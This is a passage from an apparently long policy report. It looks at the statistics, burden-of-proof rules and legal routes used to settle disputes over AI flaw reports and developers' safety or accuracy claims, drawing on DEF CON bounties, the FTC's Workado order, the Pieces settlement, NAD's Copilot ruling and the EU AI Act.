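In their example, a trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect $5 million back, so it loses money on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million back, so it profits on average. If companies test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, about 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

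To make bluffing unprofitable, the regulator has to keep the chance of a wrong acceptance low enough that:

chance of wrong acceptance × award ≤ cost of filing

The highest tolerable chance is therefore the cost divided by the award. McGregor and colleagues don't estimate the cost of filing a report at DEF CON, so the costs in this table are assumptions.

| Cost of filing a baseless report | Limit for a $50 award | Limit for a $500 award |
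|---|---|---|
| $25 | 50% | 5% |
| $10 | 20% | 2% |
| $1 | 2% | 0.2% |

If a baseless report takes $10 worth of someone's time, filing such reports breaks even when the panel mistakenly accepts one in five at an award of $50, or one in fifty at $500. The bottom row resembles the flood of jailbreaks. Someone with a working template could produce another jailbreak at very little cost, so even a small chance of $50 made it worth filing. Those jailbreaks were real, but they count as baseless in this calculation because the panel learned nothing from them that it would want to pay for. Requiring a systematic demonstration made each report more expensive to produce.

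A panel could also charge a deposit and keep it if the report fails. With a $10 filing cost and a $40 deposit, the limit for a $500 award would rise from 2% to about 9%. But a deposit would also deter honest people who can't afford to lose $40. McGregor and colleagues prefer a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which gives people with a good record better access. This penalizes bad reports without charging money, although a patients' group filing its first report would have no record.

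The award may be small compared with the value of the publicity. Suppose the registered test of 5,000 dosage questions costs $5,000 to run, and an accepted report would bring a campaign group $100,000 in donations. The limit is then 5%, which matches the earlier plan's threshold of 16 dangerous answers. If acceptance is worth $250,000, the limit falls to 2% and the threshold rises to 18.

The stricter threshold would miss more real flaws. The chance of detecting a violation would fall only from 98% to 94% if the true failure rate is 0.5%, but from 43% to 25% if it is 0.3%. A panel can use Bates and colleagues' limit to work out when bluffing stops being worthwhile, but not to decide how many real flaws it should be willing to miss. For a potentially deadly flaw, a larger test would be better than a stricter threshold on the same 5,000 questions.

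The calculation also assumes that people know when their reports are baseless. A tester who sincerely misreads the evidence will still file a report, and the panel will have to check it.

Testers often add evidence after a rejection, which gives them more chances to succeed by luck. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the method to evidence that arrives in stages. It uses a running score, like the gambler's wealth in the betting test, and a baseless claim has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a score of *a*. The panel can deter bluffing by setting the payment *r* at each score *a* so that the sum of *r*/*a* is no higher than the cost of entry.

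For example, a panel could pay $50 when the score reaches 10 and another $500 when it reaches 100. A baseless report would earn at most $5 on average from each payment, or $10 in total, so it wouldn't be worth filing if entry cost $10. The tester could stop at any point and keep what they had earned. This would be a principled version of DEF CON's two awards, provided most of the cost comes at the start, as Chugg and colleagues assume.

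### The same rule for developers' safety claims

Developers can also submit a model they know is bad, hoping it passes by chance. Suppose the test costs the developer $100,000, and a panel's confirmation that the model fails less than 1% of the time would bring in an extra $100 million in sales. The chance that a bad model passes should then be at most 0.1%, so that the developer can't expect to profit from submitting one.

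A test of 299 prompts with no failures allowed would be far too weak. A developer that knew its model failed 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing, worth $5 million on average. The panel would need 688 independent prompts without a failure to bring that chance below 0.1%. The longer test would also fail more good developers. A model with a 0.05% failure rate would pass the 299-prompt test 86% of the time and the 688-prompt test 71% of the time.

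Bates and colleagues simplify the practice of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into three rules and assume that the trials cost $50 million in total. Their figures show the effect of letting an applicant choose its better result.

| Rule | Chance that a useless drug passes | Approval value above which bluffing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both must succeed | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
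| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, either can succeed | 4.94% | about $1 billion |

A developer who runs two safety tests and submits the better one is using the rule in the bottom row. The panel should therefore count every attempt, as it should for a tester who keeps refiling.

A safety claim can also be true when tested and false a month later. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) consider a provider that secretly switches customers to a cheaper model. In the data they use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. A provider paid for each success would spend about 2.8 times as much per success on Opus, so it would have good reason to substitute Sonnet if the customer planned to leave after one success.

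If the provider is paid only for a perfect record and the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model. Velasevic and colleagues instead tie the payment to a running statistical test of which model the provider is using, so that the better model remains more profitable no matter when the customer leaves. A city buying a chatbot could withhold part of the fee and release it as evidence accumulates that the safety claim still holds.

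### Who has to prove what

Besides a standard of proof, a panel needs a rule for which side must supply the proof. In many disputes, one side holds all the relevant records, so the other side can't produce them. A sensible rule is that each side must prove claims about its own choices or about facts only it can know.

| Issue | What the tester should show | What the developer should show if it objects |
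|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Where they came from, and every result | The real mix of questions, or a better sample |
| Settings | The product, date and visible settings | The version and safeguards that were running |
| Denominator | The counts behind the tester's rate | The counts behind any rate it offers instead |
| Scope | The promise that the behaviour violates | An exclusion published before the failure |

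Developers can fairly say that the tester chose the prompts and may have discarded hundreds that didn't work, so the tester should hand over a complete log. But only the developer knows what the public asks, so its objection that "nobody asks that" shouldn't defeat a report unless it supplies evidence. When Google told the Times that Oumi's questions didn't resemble real searches, a panel could have asked Google for a confidential sample of them. Cattell and colleagues say that the panel "may" request such data. A better rule would require the data whenever a developer rejects a report on statistical grounds.

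The case for putting the burden of proof about hidden settings on the developer is particularly strong. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined AI providers' contracts and found none that guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that customers would be told about changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter the output of the same model. A tester can't be expected to prove that nothing changed when the developer never promised to announce changes.

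Developers can reasonably reply that a tester using a developer interface can switch on unusual settings, give the model strange instructions and then blame the product. The tester should therefore prove which settings and instructions they used. When Anthropic objected that some of Claude's election safeguards may have been inactive in the nonprofit's test, it was better placed than the testers to find out which ones. Under this rule, that possibility would justify an inquiry but would not settle the dispute in Anthropic's favor.

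Each side should justify the denominator it uses. If a tester reports 100 failures in 1,000 leading questions, the developer shouldn't answer with "0.001% of messages" without showing how it counted both the failures and the messages. The developer may say that this would reveal trade secrets, but it could show the counts to the panel in confidence. If it still refuses, the panel should ignore the 0.001% because nobody has checked it, even if the developer is telling the truth.

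The burden of proving whether a use was in scope should depend on how the developer wrote its model card. If the card lists forbidden uses, the developer should have to show that it had already excluded the use in question. If the card lists permitted uses, the tester should have to show that the use was on the list or that the developer advertised it.

These rules would be unfair if they required records that don't exist. The Allen Institute can't see what people ask their downloaded copies of OLMo, and a small company may not keep detailed logs. In those cases, the panel could commission a survey or a new test. It should hold missing data against a party only if that party could have produced it.

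### Is there an independent panel for AI flaws?

FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, lets a tester fill in one form and send it to several developers, incident databases and security bodies. The form has six required core fields and up to 30 in all. The system also produces a version of the report that other organisations' software can read.

Longpre and colleagues based the design on their survey of 12 reporting systems and on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. The survey did not compare what testers can do if a developer rejects a report.

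FLARE-AI sends reports, but the developer still decides what to do with them. The system doesn't offer adjudication or an appeal, though it could make a later appeal easier because each report records the model and the date and can include supporting files and statistics. FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports centrally, so a panel would have to get a copy from one of the parties.

In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), from the software company Red Hat, propose a neutral body to assign identifying numbers to AI safety hazards and a panel to resolve contested ones. The committee that assigns the numbers would initially staff the panel, so a tester might have to appeal to the people who had turned them down. The researchers also want each body to be neutral "and/or" to represent major vendors and reporters well, but a panel made up mostly of developers would represent developers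 well without being neutral.

The Disclosure Coordination Center that Stanford HAI described in April 2025 would be a public clearing house for known flaws and developers' responses. Its proposers were then discussing a pilot with possible partners. They said the center would coordinate reports, not rule on them.

None of these sources identifies a standing independent panel that could overrule a developer about an AI flaw. One may have started since June 2026 or operate privately, but as of December 2026 a tester whose report of bad medical advice is rejected probably has nowhere to appeal. A tester who reports a security vulnerability in an AI system is better off. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that the CVE system already accepts requests when a developer refuses to recognise the problem.

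Whoever sets up a panel also has to decide who pays for it. The CVE system depends heavily on a US government contract with MITRE worth $57.8 million. The Record reported that members of the CVE Board had asked for the contract's terms and received no answer. A panel funded by a single developer would have a more obvious conflict of interest. Charging every participating developer a fee that is set in advance and doesn't depend on the rulings would reduce that conflict.

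Even without a permanent panel, the two parties to a dispute could each name an expert, let those two choose a third, and write the panel's powers into the registration before the test. The agreement would need to cover deadlines, costs, access to logs and publication of the ruling. A developer that expects to lose has little reason to sign, so this would work best if both sides signed before seeing any results.

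## What do regulators and courts demand of such numbers?

Several public and industry bodies already rule on what developers say about their products, though a tester whose report is rejected may have no panel to appeal to. Most of these bodies' decisions on AI statistics so far concern advertising. American consumer law requires a seller to have a *reasonable basis* for a factual claim before making it. An agency can therefore win a case by showing that the seller had no evidence or that the evidence didn't fit the claim, without establishing the true failure rate.

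### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that guesses whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers and other people who write for a living. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* alleges that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

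The students had tested their model on several kinds of text and published the results. Workado's 98.3% was a real result, but it came from the academic text, which was the wrong population for Workado's claim. On a non-academic mix of human and AI writing, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then made a mistake of its own with the 53.2%. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission announced that "the accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent", and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the true-positive rate, which leaves out how the model treated human writing. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, 1,000 texts would have come out like this:

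| | Workado's model | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts caught, out of 500 | 266 | 250 |
| Human texts cleared, out of 500 | 479 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 50% |

On these assumptions, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, while a coin toss would flag half of them. That difference matters a great deal to a student accused of cheating. The complaint worded the coin-toss comparison more carefully than the announcement did, applying it to someone who only wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected. For that person, 53.2% is the right figure. The advertisement was still inaccurate, since 74.5% is far below the 98.3% it claimed.

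The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, any evidence that contradicts its claims, and its *confusion matrices*, which are tables of the four counts of right and wrong verdicts. A tester would need much the same records to recalculate a failure rate.

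The public won't necessarily see them, though. The Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to such a provision but doesn't contain it. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order was already sufficient. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order imposes no fine, although each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

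### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company and said that this and similar figures were "likely inaccurate". The announcement included no alternative figure and described no test, so outsiders were no better able to check the state's accusation than the company's claim.

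The rate would be very hard to establish. By the rule of three, a company trying to show a rate below one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe error. A doctor who checked one every two minutes would take 10,000 hours to check them all.

Pieces' own earlier figure was also much higher. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. That is up to 1,000 severe errors per million summaries, compared with up to ten under the later claim of less than 0.001%. The product may have improved a hundredfold, and the chief executive said that the error rate was "improving rapidly". The same announcement gave the rate as "<.001", with no percent sign. That equals 0.1%, but adding a percent sign would produce the later claim.

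The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined. If 1% of summaries contained a hallucination and one hallucination in a thousand were severe, the severe rate would be 0.001%. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that its rate was accurate and relied on an independently developed classification of risk by severity, and that the industry had no common classification for errors in hospital summaries (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). The lack of a common classification is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a standard, but a hospital reading "one per 100,000" still needed to know which errors the company had excluded. It also needed to know whether the rate was measured before or after human correction, since Pieces credited its low rate partly to human supervision.

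Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) quotes the settlement's requirement that Pieces disclose the "meaning or definition" of any accuracy measure it advertises and how it calculates it. Pieces paid no penalty and denied any violation. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the requirement doesn't apply if an independent auditor's findings support the advertised figure. It would have been better to require both disclosure and an audit, because a reader who knows only that an auditor approved the number still doesn't know which errors count as severe.

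### What Copilot's users said

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, issues recommendations but cannot fine anyone. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reviewed claims about Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, including the claim that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" over six, ten and more than ten weeks, respectively.

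Microsoft's evidence was a survey of 885 users who rated their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits. NAD ruled that the survey measured perceived productivity, but that the claim's precise percentages and time periods conveyed an objective result, even though it used the word "say". It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with the ruling but said it would comply.

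The ruling is strict, because the advertisement did report what users said. But NAD didn't discuss another weakness in the claim. The survey seems to have compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, so some of the rise from 67% to 75% could have come from disappointed users quitting before the tenth week.

NAD was more receptive to Microsoft's usage records. The advertisements implied that Copilot could handle files without important limits, but it could summarise at most 80,000 words and rewrite at most 3,000. Microsoft submitted customer complaints and a record of failed or shortened responses from a typical work week. NAD found the number of failures "very small" and concluded that the limits didn't affect how people used the product. The decision omits the numbers of failures and attempts. People who already knew about the limits may have stopped trying long files,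 which would lower the failure rate even though the limits still inconvenienced them.

Microsoft withdrew five other figures during the inquiry, including "completing everyday tasks 29% faster" and a projected return of up to 457%, so NAD never reviewed them. The case is therefore not evidence that the 29% figure was false or that NAD approved it.

### Europe's power to examine a model

All three of these cases began with something the developer had advertised, but the European Union's AI Act allows an official test even if the developer has advertised nothing. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's answers to its questions are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. The office may also investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly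 after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and it can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access. Article 92 also lets the AI Office begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026 sets out the detailed procedure, including the developer's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. There has been little time to see how this works in practice.

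These powers would solve several of the problems that outside testers face, but testers can't invoke them. Someone who found dangerous answers from the dosage chatbot would have to persuade the panel or the AI Office to act. They would also have to argue that the problem is systemic. This is possible because the Act's definition includes serious effects on public health, but it would be hard to do with 100 failures on leading questions.

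The AI Act also limits the defence that a failure happened outside the intended use. It defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must assess the dangers of both intended use and such misuse. If a medical system's instructions say "not for children", its developer would still have to consider that parents will use it for children. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't classed as high-risk, however, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties.

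### Evidence after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after December 9, 2026. It applies when a defective product kills or injures someone, including through medically recognised psychological harm, or damages their property or data. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. In disputes like the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, what the company should have expected would then matter more than what its usage policy prohibited.

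The directive also changes who has to produce the evidence. An injured person must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but it must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

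If the dosage chatbot told a patient to take a dangerous amount and the patient ended up in hospital, the transcript and medical records would probably make a claim plausible. The patient could then ask for the system prompt, the version history and the developer's own test results. The company could also ask for disclosure, for example of the patient's other conversations. A researcher who found the same flaw without being hurt could not use the directive.

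### What was the model supposed to predict?

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, including a developer's records, through *discovery*. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers suing it over copyright. OpenAI wanted to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. The full sample is much more useful for statistics, because the irrelevant conversations are part of the denominator of any rate calculated from them.

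Even with every record available, the two sides may be measuring different things. *When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild* (Scott, 2025) gives the example of a clothing retailer that buys a tool to recommend sizes and then sees many returns from customers who used it. The "correct size" could be the one a customer is most likely to buy or the one they are most likely to keep. A tool that predicts purchases well could do badly at preventing returns, so both sides could bring accurate figures to court.

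The retailer's return rates alone don't show whether the tool increased or reduced returns. Suppose customers who used the tool returned 30% of their orders and everyone else returned 20%. If people mostly use the tool when they are hard to fit, they might have returned 36% without it, in which case the tool reduced their returns by a sixth. Scott suggests offering the tool to a randomly chosen group of customers. In *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute*, Scott adds that a claim about live performance needs evidence from live use or something close to it, whereas a claim about a benchmark may depend on the benchmark alone. By that test, Workado's evidence would have supported an advertisement about academic abstracts.

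A changed environment doesn't automatically excuse the developer either. Scott argues that if the vendor knew the retailer's range changes every season, the vendor may have been expected to foresee the change and monitor for it.

### When experts disagree

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method that the expert applied reliably. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have asked whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it.

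In a lawsuit over the dosage chatbot, one expert might testify that it failed on 100 of 1,000 leading questions, and another might testify that it fails on 0.2% of all dosage questions. A judge could reasonably admit both figures, since each may be a sound estimate of what it measures, and let the jury decide which one matters. The judge would have better grounds to stop the first expert from saying that one in ten people who ask about a dose gets a dangerous answer. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a court may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

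If the two experts disagree about what the logs contain, the judge can appoint a third under Rule 706. Both sides can propose names, question the expert before the trial and cross-examine them during it. The expert could draw a fresh sample of questions and have pharmacists grade the answers without telling them which side would benefit. Judges seldom use this power because it costs money and jurors may give the court's expert more weight than the evidence deserves.

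### The legal risk in a published safety claim

New state laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents, which then become evidence about whether their other statements are true. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to publish a safety framework and a report on each model they deploy, send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

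Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, warn that investors could compare these documents with executives' public statements. Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, while its reports to regulators had to describe what happened. In March 2025 a court allowed investors' main claims to proceed, partly because the two accounts differed.

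The same court dismissed the complaint about calling the cars "fully driverless", because investors would have taken that to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. But it let investors sue over whether the cars met "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term.

Pao and colleagues conclude that companies should prefer plain language that is harder to measure against a definition. This is sensible advice for their clients, but it makes testers' work harder. An adversary can try to disprove a developer's promise to give dangerous answers to at most 0.2% of dosage questions, but has almost nothing to test in a promise to "take safety seriously". Regulators could reduce the advantage of vague promises by requiring rates with definitions and margins of error, as Texas partly did with Pieces. The state laws won't help with most disputes over flaws because they concentrate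 on catastrophic risks, which wouldn't normally include bad advice about paracetamol.

### Which route helps an outside tester?

| Route | Speed | Access to the developer's records | Protection for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer agencies | Workado: final order 14 months after the claims ended | Can demand documents | No general protection |
| NAD | Usually months | Whatever the advertiser submits | None |
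| European Commission | Too new to judge | Can request the model and source code | Official access for experts it appoints |
| US lawsuit | Cruise: 15 months until a ruling that the case could proceed | Discovery | None, and the other side can question the tester |
| EU product liability | Not yet in force | Disclosure after a plausible claim | None |

Outsiders can usually examine less through the faster routes. Even those are too slow to preserve a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, so a tester would still need complete logs from the day of the test.

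Testers also take legal risks. Developers' terms of service may forbid the tests, and in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who get around technical restrictions to study bias and other harms in AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a Department of Energy programme to test the most advanced AI systems, but it wouldn't give a journalist or a patients' group a right to test a chatbot.

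Regulators and courts rule on developers' claims much more often than on testers' methods. The closest well-known dispute involves the social network X, which sued the campaign group Media Matters in November 2023 over published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside extremist posts. X alleged that the group had followed only extremists and big brands, then refreshed the page until the pairings appeared. X also said that fewer than 50 of the day's 5.5 billion advertisement views had been next to the posts in question.

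In this report's terms, Media Matters made an existence claim using an unusual prompt distribution and many tries, and X replied with a very large denominator. A federal judge in Texas let the lawsuit proceed in August 2024. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling didn't decide whether the screenshots were misleading or whether repeated refreshing was a fair way to test.
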